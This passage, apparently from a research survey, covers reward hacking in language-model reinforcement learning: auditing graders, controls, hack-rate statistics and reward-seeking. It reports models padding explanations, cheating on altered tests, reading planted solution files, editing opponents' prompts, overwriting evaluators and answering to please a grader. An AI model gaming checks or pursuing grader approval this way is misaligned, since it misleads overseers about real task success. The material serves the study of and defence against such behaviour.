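A second model can do the checking instead. Kirchner and colleagues applied prover–verifier games to language models in 2024. In these games, a verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and a prover learns to write solutions that the verifier accepts. Some provers try to get wrong solutions accepted, and the verifier trains on their attempts. This is meant to make the verifier harder to fool, but it still learns from known answers.

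Some newer contests between models use majority votes instead of known answers. He and colleagues describe R-Zero, in which one model invents problems and another learns to solve them, using the majority vote among its own answers as the training target. The first model gets the highest reward when the solver's confidence is about 50%. This keeps the problems challenging, but it also favours problems on which the vote is less reliable and which, if Ding is right, are most likely to amplify a shared bias.

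In a simpler arrangement, the policy checks its own solutions using a separate prompt. He et al. tried this on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Around step 200, the policy began to exploit its own checker and the rewards became less accurate, but their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50% while the true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned model improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two checking prompts, but the base model learned with only one of them. A program can check Countdown answers exactly, so the result may not carry over to tasks where checking is difficult.

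### When to use these targets, and when to stop

These targets are most useful for short training runs on a small set of problems, with a starting model whose most common answer is usually right. In He and colleagues' experiments, training by majority vote on 40 competition problems improved performance without a later collapse. Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model is suitable. If a model is right half the time, the correct answer might be its most common one on nearly every problem or on only half of them. A developer should therefore check how often the most common answer is correct on a sample of problems with known answers.

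He et al. also propose a test of whether a model will benefit from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. They train the model by majority vote and record the "model collapse step", the point at which fewer than 1% of its rewards match those based on correct answers. Among seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as training all seven in full. By their own definition, measuring how many rewards match requires correct answers, although they say the test needs none.

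A high vote reward is not a warning sign by itself, because it also approached 1 in the stable runs on 32 problems. Falling accuracy of the voted labels is a better signal, and a developer can track it with correct answers for a small sample of the training problems. Without correct answers, a developer can still watch for entropy that drops unusually fast, responses that become very short or repetitive, and the same answer to unrelated problems. Varied answers do not prove that training is safe, since the answers from Ding's network stayed balanced while its accuracy fell to chance.

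## Auditing a target before training on it

A grader's errors are easiest to find before training starts. In an audit, the developer gives the grader a set of responses of known quality, called probes, and measures how often it ranks them wrongly.

### Building the probes

The developer first writes down the intended goal precisely enough to say which of two responses is better. Because the audit is checking the candidate grader, the developer needs a separate reference measure to compare responses, such as a known correct solution, a much larger set of tests or expert judgement.

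The probes for each prompt should include good responses, partial ones, wrong ones, and padded ones that bury a correct answer in irrelevant material. They should also include samples from the starting policy, because training will reinforce responses like these first.

Developers can also make probes automatically by corrupting correct outputs, which can expose faults that an attacker misses. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested the graders of 40 scientific tasks this way, using changes such as rescaling numbers, shuffling rows and deleting values. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations of the minimum were missing. Rajan had also instructed an AI agent to look for weaknesses in these graders. The agent finished four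 of the five tasks and earned no reward on any of those four.

Another method is fuzzing, or feeding a program many unusual inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) compares faulty graders with stricter versions on such inputs. The faults include accepting the first number in a response as the final answer and treating printed text as evidence that a program works.

### Selection error and the sign of the gap

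The developer then scores every probe with the candidate grader and compares pairs of probes that differ in true quality. The selection error is

(number of pairs ranked wrongly + half the number of ties) / number of pairs

Suppose the grader ranks seven of ten pairs correctly, reverses two and gives both responses the same score in one. Its selection error is (2 + 0.5)/10 = 0.25, compared with 0 for a perfect grader and 0.5 for a coin toss. With only ten pairs the standard error is about 0.13, so a real audit needs hundreds of pairs.

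A low average error can hide a serious weakness. Suppose one pair in five compares a padded answer with a concise one, and the grader gets all of these wrong and every other pair right. Its selection error is only 0.2, but it always prefers the padded answer, so a policy could exploit it by learning to pad. Developers should calculate the error separately for each kind of probe and note mistakes that recur across many prompts, since these can spread further in training.

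The signed gap is the average of the grader's score minus the true score, with both on the same scale. If three responses have true scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the grader gives them 0.9, 1.0 and 0.2, the gap is +0.2. A grader is called optimistic if its gap is positive, meaning it over-scores on average, and pessimistic if its gap is negative.

The gap doesn't measure how well a grader ranks. A grader that scores everything 0.3 too low has a gap of −0.3, but its selection error is zero and its GRPO advantages are the same as a perfect grader's.

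### How soon the score saturates

GRPO learns only from groups whose scores differ. If a pass/fail grader accepts each response with probability p, the chance that a group of eight gets identical marks is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

This is 0.8% when p is 50%, 43% when p is 90% and 92% when p is 99%. When p is 99%, the score has saturated and training has almost stopped. This does no harm if the responses are good by then, but with a lenient grader the score can saturate while they are still poor.

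Probes can't show how quickly this will happen, because it depends on the policy. The developer needs a short pilot run that records both the reference measure and the share of groups with identical scores.

### An experiment with an exact reference

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of audit predicts what training will do, using a task where a program can compute the true quality of every response.

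The task is to explain why a gate, an ordered list of access rules, allowed or blocked an AI agent's request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the number of past violations. There are 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all.

A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values settles the decision, whatever the other features are. It is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any feature would make it insufficient. The exact reward compares the features that an explanation cites with these minimal reasons:

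- Precision (P) is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason.
- Recall (R) is the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation covers.
- The reward is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length and for misstating the decision.

One explanation from late in training cited eight features, of which three mattered. Its precision was 3/8, its recall was 1 and its reward was 0.55. The sufficiency proxy, a grader that checks only whether the cited features are sufficient, gave it 1.00. Adding irrelevant features can't make a sufficient set insufficient, so this grader can't detect padding.

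The sufficiency proxy was one of seven degraded graders, each with a fault in one part of the exact reward. The researchers audited six of them on 60 requests, using explanations that cited a full minimal reason, half of one, every feature, no features, or only irrelevant features, or that stated the wrong decision. The outcome-only grader, which checks only the stated decision, had a selection error of 0.504 because both good and bad explanations usually state the right decision. The sufficiency proxy's error was 0.208. A grader missing one important rule got 10% of decisions wrong, but its selection error was only 0.042.

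A second audit used the gates from the training set and included the seventh grader, a language model. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against each grader for 150 steps. Its true reward on unseen gates started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final values, they come from two random seeds.

| Grader | Fault | Selection error | Signed gap | True reward after training |
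|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | None | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Ignores the reasons | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency proxy | Ignores padding | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Leaves out precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Noisy | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse | Confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
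| Outdated | Lacks one rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model | May misidentify cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

Arunkumar and colleagues describe four outcomes.

Training on the sufficiency proxy led to gaming. The training score ended at 0.940 on unseen gates, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations became slightly shorter, so a developer watching only their length would have missed the added features. Training on the recall-only grader led to the same behaviour.

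The outcome-only score starved the model of training signal. It reached its maximum almost at once, 137 of the 150 steps produced no update, and the model never learned to give better reasons.

Random noise diluted the training signal. True reward ended at 0.821 when the grader misread 5% of features and at 0.641 when it misread 30%. The noisy grader's own score fell even faster, so the problem was visible in the training curve.

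Training on the coarse, outdated and language-model graders caused no clear harm. These graders ranked most responses correctly, and the policies trained on them did about as well as those trained on the exact reward. The language model over-scored the starting policy's responses, giving an average of 0.884 when the true average was 0.731, and the researchers had informally expected it to be gamed. The audit suggested that it would not be, and the training result agreed, though it came from a single run.

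### How much the sign of the gap matters

Arunkumar and colleagues summarised their results with a formula:

damage ≈ β · s · u

Here damage is the true reward lost compared with training on the exact reward, s is the selection error, and u is the share of steps that update the policy. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so the researchers advise developers to prefer a pessimistic grader when they must choose.

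The table gives only weak support for this advice. The noisy grader and the sufficiency proxy had similar selection errors and did similar damage, about 0.2 each. Optimism looks worse in the formula because the sufficiency proxy did its damage in fewer updates. The practical difference in these runs was that the damage didn't show in the sufficiency proxy's score.

The researchers also fitted the formula after the runs had finished, so it needed testing on new ones. They rewrote the training code and varied the model, the numerical precision and the amount of earlier fine-tuning. Training on the sufficiency proxy gave lower true reward than training on the exact reward in all ten new comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The new runs also gave better evidence about the sign. In a setup close to the original, the sufficiency proxy lowered true reward by 0.083 and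 0.093 with two seeds, while the noisy grader lowered it by 0.018 and 0.012.

The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency proxy caused an average loss of 0.218 in the original runs, but losses of only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. For one run, the formula predicted a loss of 0.311, and the actual loss was 0.084. The researchers tested several explanations, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for the difference. Starting ability mattered for a Phi model, whose loss was indistinguishable from zero at first but rose to 0.087 when the researchers fine-tuned it more before reinforcement learning.

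Starvation was also less safe than it first appeared. In one new run, training on the outcome-only grader caused a drop of 0.094, as large as the drop from the sufficiency proxy, while the outcome-only grader's score stayed at the maximum. With so few updates guided by quality, the policy can drift without the score changing.

The training evidence comes from one kind of task and models of about 4 billion parameters. The researchers tried to extend it to 14 real access policies. The audit gave similar results there, with selection errors of 0.488 for the outcome-only grader and 0.165 for the sufficiency proxy. But the task was so easy that, in most runs, most training steps produced no update, and none of the damage was distinguishable from zero.

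Tests on the real policies also revealed a weakness in the reference measure. A model that had learned to pad on the artificial gates cited nearly every feature on the real ones, yet it had the highest average score of the six models tested. The differences in score were within the margin of error. The program computed its formula exactly, but the formula did not penalise padding enough. A developer should test the written goal on padded examples before using it to judge a grader.

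### Auditing existing test suites

For code, a larger test suite can serve as the reference measure. Before the training experiment described earlier, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model. A problem's leakiness is the share of programs that fail the larger suite among those that pass the original tests.

Leakiness predicted which problems would produce false positives in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On problems the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded responses were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The result held in two other model families, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.70. The audit also showed which test suites to repair first, since 18 of the 250 accounted for about half of the false positives.

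However, the audit predicted which errors training would reward but not how much harm they would do, and in that experiment they did almost none.

Rajan used a language model to write incorrect patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The first version of the study reported that 14 of 49 tasks (28.5%) accepted an incorrect patch. Rajan later compared the behaviour of each patch with that of the official fix and found that, on three of the 14 tasks, the only patches that passed were equivalent to the official fix. This lowered the rate to 22.4%.

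The rate also depends on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for 28 of the tasks when it could see part of the official fix, and for 14 when it could not. The sample came from only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects, so none of these figures describes the whole benchmark.

A grader can accept wrong solutions that models rarely submit. On another coding benchmark, DeepSWE 1.1, Rajan's attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks, or 8%. Among 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, the study confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. Both figures are lower bounds, and language models made the final judgements. Training on the same graders could raise the second figure towards the first.

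### Repairing the grader and checking the repair

After finding a fault, the developer changes the grader and runs the audit again. The developer should run the repaired grader to confirm that it rejects the bad response and still accepts the good one.

Rajan's first version reported repairing 9 of 11 faulty coding tasks, the figure that Gupta and Joshi cite. That count relied on a language model to classify whether each new test would catch the exploit, without running the tests. Three of the 11 tasks were not hackable to begin with. Rajan later ran the new tests on the other eight and found that only two had been repaired. A bug in the pipeline had aimed many of those tests at the wrong exploits, but an earlier run without this bug did no better. In that run, the language model classified seven tasks as repaired, and running the tests confirmed one.

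Stricter tests can also reject correct solutions. On one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), added tests cut the false-positive rate from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the share of correct solutions accepted fell from 100% to 80.52%. The researchers kept the new tests because the problem had subtleties that the original tests missed. On another problem, the added inputs took so long to process that most correct solutions timed out. Their remedy is to limit how many correct solutions the new tests may reject, and to remove the worst tests first.

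Rubrics need the same two checks, and *Rubric Armor* includes both in its revisions. The repeat audit should include new probes, because a grader that a developer has adjusted to fit the old probes will look better on those than it really is.

### Responses outside the probe set

An audit covers only the responses produced for it, and training can lead the policy to produce others. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *Gaia2*, a benchmark from Meta in which AI agents use simulated phone apps. Its grader compares each action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a list of correct actions. It requires an exact match for details such as an email's identifier and uses a language model to judge free text.

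The researchers first altered correct actions in ways they knew should or should not change the grader's verdict, then checked whether it did. They noted that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors". They also labelled 450 real attempts by hand. The grader's verdicts matched 98% of the labels, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. A language model that judged each whole attempt against a list of criteria matched only 72% of the labels, and 53% of the attempts it accepted were correct.

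When the researchers used an early version of the grader for reinforcement learning, the policy learned to exploit it on search tasks, where the only action to grade is the final message. The policy filled this message with increasingly complex code and no useful answer, and the language model accepted it. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on message style, and saw no further gaming in later runs. High accuracy on attempts by ordinary agents is weak evidence that a grader will reject such messages, because ordinary agents rarely write them.

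An audit can also miss false positives simply because its samples are small. Programs written during training exposed false positives on 74 problems that Zhang's audit had marked as clean, based on a median of 14 passing samples per problem. If 19% of a problem's passing programs are wrong, a sample of 14 will include no wrong ones about 5% of the time. The additional problems hardly changed the overall false-positive rate, but a policy can still earn undeserved reward on each of them.

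Labelling new probes may also become harder as policies improve. In an exploratory test, Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge code without running it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated a correct program above a false positive 89% of the time when a small model had written the code, but 62% of the time when it had written the code itself. A second model did about as badly on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's code, so the drop was not clearly due to favouritism towards its own work. The two sets of code also differed in other ways, and the test covered only short Python problems. Still, a developer auditing a grader for a strong policy should not rely on a language model's reading to decide which probes are correct, and should run the code or consult an independent reference where possible.

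## Designing the experiment that shows whether a target was gamed

An audit predicts which of a grader's errors a policy might exploit, but a training experiment is needed to show whether it does. The experiment has to establish that reward hacking occurred and that a flaw in the target caused it. Showing that a target resists gaming is harder, because a policy may fail to hack even a flawed target if training is too short or the model is too weak to find the flaw.

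### The reference measure and its own errors

Training must never use the reference measure, not even to choose which checkpoint to keep. The cleanest reference is a program that computes the true answer. In the digit task of Moya and colleagues, a program checked all twelve digits of each answer while the grader checked only the last two, so the researchers could tell exactly which rewarded answers were wrong.

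Where no program can do this, the reference has to be people or a language model, ideally one from a different family than the grader. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to judge the proxy reward and either GPT-5-mini or GPT-5 to judge the true one, so a response that misleads the grader may also mislead the reference. Using several models helps less than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. They also describe a study in which policies trained with reasoning models as graders learned to write answers that also fooled the reference model, and reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative writing benchmark.

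The reference's error can also change during a run. Suppose it accepts every correct response and a share f of the wrong ones. If the true accuracy is a, then

measured accuracy = a + (1 − a) · f

If training lowers true accuracy, a, from 60% to 50% but makes wrong answers more persuasive, so that the share the grader accepts, f, rises from 5% to 40%, measured accuracy rises from 62% to 70%. The developer can find f at the start and end of the run by labelling a sample by hand each time, and then solve for a. Shifts of this size occur, at least outside reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. They propose a reporting standard that includes error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

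### What to record, and for how long

The developer should plot the proxy and the reference throughout the run. In the weak-grader medical run described earlier, the HealthBench score peaked partway through and then fell, but still ended above its starting value. The first and last values alone would have suggested steady improvement.

Averages can also hide damage. In one study of self-generated rewards that Gupta and Joshi review, models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, while their single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose. Running several attempts at each problem and reporting the results by problem would reveal this loss.

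Some hacks also take a long time to appear. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that failed in their first attempts to overwrite their evaluator, went back to doing the task legitimately, then tried again and succeeded. If training had stopped during the legitimate period, the policies would have seemed to have recovered. In another run, the training reward diverged from the reference only around step 450.

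The environment must contain a flaw that the model exploits when trained without the defence. Most off-the-shelf models in *Countdown-Code* never learned to tamper, so a defence tested on one of them would have appeared to prevent all tampering even if it had no effect. The defended run should last at least as long as the undefended run took to hack, and it should reach a similar KL divergence, since a defence that only slows learning will also delay hacking.

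### Control runs

A convincing study compares several runs that differ in one respect each:

| Run | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Untrained model with a good prompt | To check that the improvement required training |
| Random reward | To measure how much improvement occurs without any information about quality |
| Exact or patched grader | To check that the flaw caused the damage |
| Flawed target, no defence | To confirm that this model can find and exploit the flaw |
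| Flawed target with the defence | To measure the effect of the defence |

The exact grader must match the flawed one except for the flaw. In one environment in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, some multiple-choice questions come with a hint, and the proxy rewards the hinted answer. The true reward uses the same code but always rewards the correct answer. Any difference between runs trained on the two rewards must then come from the hint or from chance. If training on the true reward would take too many resources, a patched grader can take its place, like the one with renamed trains that Helff and colleagues used. If quality also falls in training with the patched grader, the cause is something other than the flaw, such as the learning rate.

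The untrained model also needs a fair test. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, reviewing claims about reinforcement learning, argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model prompted with worked examples or a request for step-by-step reasoning. The prompt can make a large difference. One Qwen model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 with its default prompt and 64.4% when researchers made it begin each answer by proposing to use Python.

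### Why a random reward belongs among the controls

Those researchers were Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, the study behind the random-reward result mentioned earlier. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under five different rewards:

| Response earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
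| It matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It puts any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Suppose a developer trains this model on a new target and reports a gain of 25 points. That is close to the gain from rewarding correct answers (the first row), but less than 4 points above the gain from rewarding answers by coin toss.

Unlike the Qwen models, OLMo2-7B improved only when rewarded for correct answers, and Llama models gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues also reran TTRL, the majority-vote method of Zuo and colleagues, on ten models. It consistently improved Qwen models but rarely helped the others. Even for Qwen, the benefit of uninformative rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended.

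A random reward favours no response on average, so its effect on accuracy is surprising. Shao and colleagues suspect the cause is clipping, a rule in GRPO that removes the incentive to raise a token's probability beyond a fixed multiple of its old value, such as 1.2. At that multiple, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a limit of 0.6, but a token at 0.85 has a limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Random rewards therefore reinforce whatever the model already tends to write. This Qwen model tended to write Python code in its reasoning, and responses with code were more often correct. The share of responses containing code rose from 65% to more than 90%. Without clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved accuracy, although it still rose or fell by chance in single runs.

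Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contaminated benchmarks instead. Part of their evidence is that the Qwen model can complete truncated MATH-500 problems, as described earlier. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, only accurate rewards led to steady improvement, and random rewards made training unstable. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model getting used to the chat template, the fixed formatting around each prompt. Removing the template raised the untrained model's score to about the level that training reached.

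Neither explanation has settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the clipping effect is too small to teach a model anything and reports similar gains on Llama and QwQ models. It proposes that random rewards do less harm to models that are already accurate. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo improved on freshly generated problems, which contamination cannot explain. In the same paper, two OLMo checkpoints were trained on the same responses with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9, so the quality of the rewarded responses can't fully explain the gains either.

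Another of their experiments used random tokens as questions. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. This fits the view that such training brings out an ability the model already has but does not use reliably. A developer can use the control without knowing whether that view is right, but the control has to use the same model, prompts and benchmark as the main experiment.

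### Tasks on which hacks can be counted

In most environments, a person or a language model must decide whether a response is a hack. Two benchmarks remove this judgement by design.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. A program that follows the specification fails, so every pass counts as a cheat. They instructed the model to stop and report a faulty test. The benchmark has 349 tasks from real software projects and 103 self-contained problems. Each comes in two versions, one with a single wrong expected value and one with two tests that contradict each other.

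GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software tasks whose tests contained a single wrong value, but on only 2.9% of the self-contained problems. On software tasks with contradictory tests, the rates were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. When the models could end the task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate dropped to 9% and o3's to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. On the self-contained problems, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. A hack rate therefore depends on the prompt and tools as well as the model, so a study that compares two training targets has to keep the prompt and tools the same.

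The benchmark counts only cheats that succeed, so a model that tries to cheat and fails looks honest. The altered tests may contain mistakes. Zhong and colleagues discarded up to 8.8% of the altered software tasks because the original solution or an empty one passed, but they could not run this check on the self-contained problems. Because the altered tasks have no honest solution, the cheating rates cannot be applied to ordinary tasks.

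Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, left the honest route open. Their agents play text games such as Wordle and Battleship with access to a simulated file system. The researchers planted opportunities there, including a file with the solution, a bug in the game's code and the opponent's prompt, which the agent can read or edit. A program records each use. The table shows six of the twelve models, with hack rates for each opportunity and the share of hack-free games that the model won:

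| Model | Solution file | Bug | Reading prompt | Editing prompt | Average hack rate | Hack-free games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.0% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% | 56.9% |
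| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% | 50.7% |

Gemini exploited the bug least of the six models but edited its opponent's prompt most, so how often a model uses one kind of hack poorly predicts how often it uses another. The samples are also small. Each model has at most 40 chances to read the prompt, from five attempts in each of eight two-player games, so an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

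Some of the recorded hacks may not have been attempts to cheat. The game rules don't forbid opening files, and an agent may open one while exploring. A weak model may also trigger the bug by accident. Roth and colleagues point to reasoning in which models acknowledged the rules before breaking them, which supports counting those cases as cheating.

Most models hacked more as the games got harder, but in *ImpossibleBench*, models cheated more on versions of tasks that were originally easy. A likely reason is that a harder game makes honest play less attractive without making the planted file harder to open, whereas cheating on a hard software task still requires understanding the code.

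Both benchmarks measure finished models. To learn what a training target does, a developer has to run the benchmarks before and after training on that target, and again for each control.

### Capability beside the hack rate

A model can have a low hack rate because it learned nothing. Gemma 4 31B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have nearly the same hack rate in the table, but Gemma won far fewer games. Defences against hacking can also lower performance. Hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* cut cheating almost to zero, but models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

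Gupta and Joshi describe a defence that passes this check. It penalised responses whose internal representations resembled a known shortcut. This cut the hack rate of a small Phi model from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised the share of coding problems it solved from 1.2% to 12.0%. Writing tasks have no pass rate, so *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses a language model to label degenerate answers as well as hacks. The labels make it possible to notice when a model lowers its hack rate by writing nonsense.

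The win rate in hack-free games can overstate the skill of a model that hacks selectively. Suppose two models each play five easy games and five hard ones, and both win the easy games honestly. One hacks all the hard games, and the other plays them honestly and loses. The first has a hack-free win rate of 100% and the second 50%. It is fairer to divide honest wins by all games played, which gives both models 50%.

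### What zero observed hacks can prove

Suppose a trained model completes n independent episodes, meaning full attempts at a task, without a hack. If its true hack rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If 300 episodes contain no hacks, the upper bound on the hack rate is 1.0%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the developer needs 2,995 episodes without a hack. One hack raises the requirement to about 4,740 episodes, and two raise it to about 6,300.

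A model whose true hack rate is below the claimed limit can still fail such a test. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the chance of seeing no hacks in 2,995 episodes is 22%. At 0.01%, it is 74%. A developer who expects a rate close to the limit should plan for more episodes and let the model pass with a few hacks.

The calculation assumes that the study detects every hack. If it detects only a share s of them, the bound becomes about 3/(n · s). The language models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors caught 42% to 65% of the cheats on software tasks. If such a monitor finds no hacks in 300 episodes, the upper bound on the true rate is between 1.5% and 2.4%.

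### Why many episodes do not replace several runs

A claim about a training method needs evidence from several training runs, because the same method can produce very different models. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy trained against a language model grader collapsed in 5 of 10 random seeds, mostly into empty answers that the grader accepted. A researcher who trained only one model would have had an even chance of missing this, however many episodes they sampled from that model.

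The same formula applies to runs. If k independent runs all show no hacking, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs in which hacking would occur is 1 − 0.05^(1/k). This is 95% for one run, 45% for five and 26% for ten, and it takes 59 runs without hacking to get below 5%. Few developers can do that many, so they should report the bound for the number of runs they did.

When episodes come in clusters, their effective number is approximately

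n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of episodes per cluster and ρ is the correlation between episodes in the same cluster. Three runs with 1,000 episodes each and a correlation of 0.1 are worth about 30 independent episodes. Prompts form clusters too. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among a rule-based checker's errors on eight responses to the same prompt, which makes the eight worth about 1.7. Roth and colleagues found an extreme case in agents that remember earlier games. Once an agent had hacked, it almost always did so again, so the later games in a series add little independent evidence. The hack rates in the table count each series once.

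Studies should report the full spread of results across seeds alongside the average. In one group of 16 random-reward runs by Mao and colleagues, accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 4.5 points. The best run reached 80.0%, so a study that showed only that run would have reported a gain of 66.5 points.

The experiment also needs different model families, which extra seeds can't replace. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model, and *Spurious Rewards* shows how misleading results from that family can be. Model size should vary too, because a larger model may find a flaw in the target that a smaller one can't.

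### Decisions to make before the first run

Before seeing any results, the developer should write down the hypothesis, the reference measure, the number of seeds, the length of training and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints of equal true quality, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 2 points. The highest-scoring checkpoint will, on average, look about 3.7 points better than it is. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another removes this bias.

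Counts of hacks also need a stopping rule. A model that hacks in 1% of episodes has a 5% chance of completing 300 episodes without a hack. If the developer treats each failed batch as a one-off and runs another 300 episodes, the chance of at least one clean batch in five is 22%.

Researchers who hope to find no harm should also state in advance how large an effect would matter. Otherwise, they can run a noisy experiment with two seeds and report "no significant difference" even if the damage is serious. Zhang's preregistered study of weak coding tests avoided this problem by reporting an upper confidence bound on the benefit of stronger tests. Readers can compare that bound with the smallest loss they would care about.

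## Testing whether the trained model pursues reward

Thousands of test episodes without a hack are good evidence that a model does not game its grader, but not that it is indifferent to reward. It may be doing the task properly only because it believes the grader rewards that.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can game its target without seeking reward, for example by skipping difficult tests out of habit. A reward-seeker may also never hack if its grader is accurate. The paper gives an example from a late checkpoint (a copy saved during training) of OpenAI's o3. A user asked for an odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the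 grader and gave an even number.

### Why good behaviour under grading is ambiguous

If a grader rewards exactly the intended behaviour, a model that tries to do what its developers intend will give the same answers as a reward-seeker, which tries to satisfy the grader. Episodes with such a grader therefore provide no evidence about which kind of model a developer has. A developer who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model was a reward-seeker should still think so after 10,000 of these episodes.

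A reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly earns full reward, so training has nothing to penalise. If it misbehaves and developers train against the misbehaviour, it may learn only what the grader rewards in that setting. When the grader is flawed or absent, a reward-seeker behaves differently from a model that doesn't pursue reward, and those are the cases in which developers most need the model to behave well by itself.

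Reading the model's reasoning can reveal reward-seeking, but it misses some cases. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so they took some of those actions without writing about a grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, where a monitor of the model's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

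A tester could state a grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it. A capable model may recognise this as a test. In one transcript, the model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. OpenAI notes that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

### Whether reward becomes a goal

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes a model without necessarily becoming something the model wants. In the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, each update is

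change in parameters ∝ advantage × gradient of log π(y | x)

The advantage is not part of the model's input when it generates a response, and the model need not have any concept of reward. When a model is rewarded for fixing a bug, the update strengthens whatever produced the fix, which might be a habit of reading error messages carefully. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if they helped produce the response.

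Turner compared this with addiction. A person can know that a drug would be intensely rewarding and avoid it for that reason, because their present values decide whether they try it. Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward, but only under conditions such as trying every action in every state. A language model samples a tiny fraction of its possible responses, so it may never produce the one that would get the highest reward.

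Critics answered that people are a poor guide because reinforcement may explain only part of how human brains learn. They also pointed out that real graders are imperfect. Wherever the grader and the intended task disagree, a policy that tracks the grader gets more reward, so ordinary training favours tracking it even without unusual exploration. Turner's argument still supports the claim that reward-seeking is not inevitable, but it doesn't establish when to expect it.

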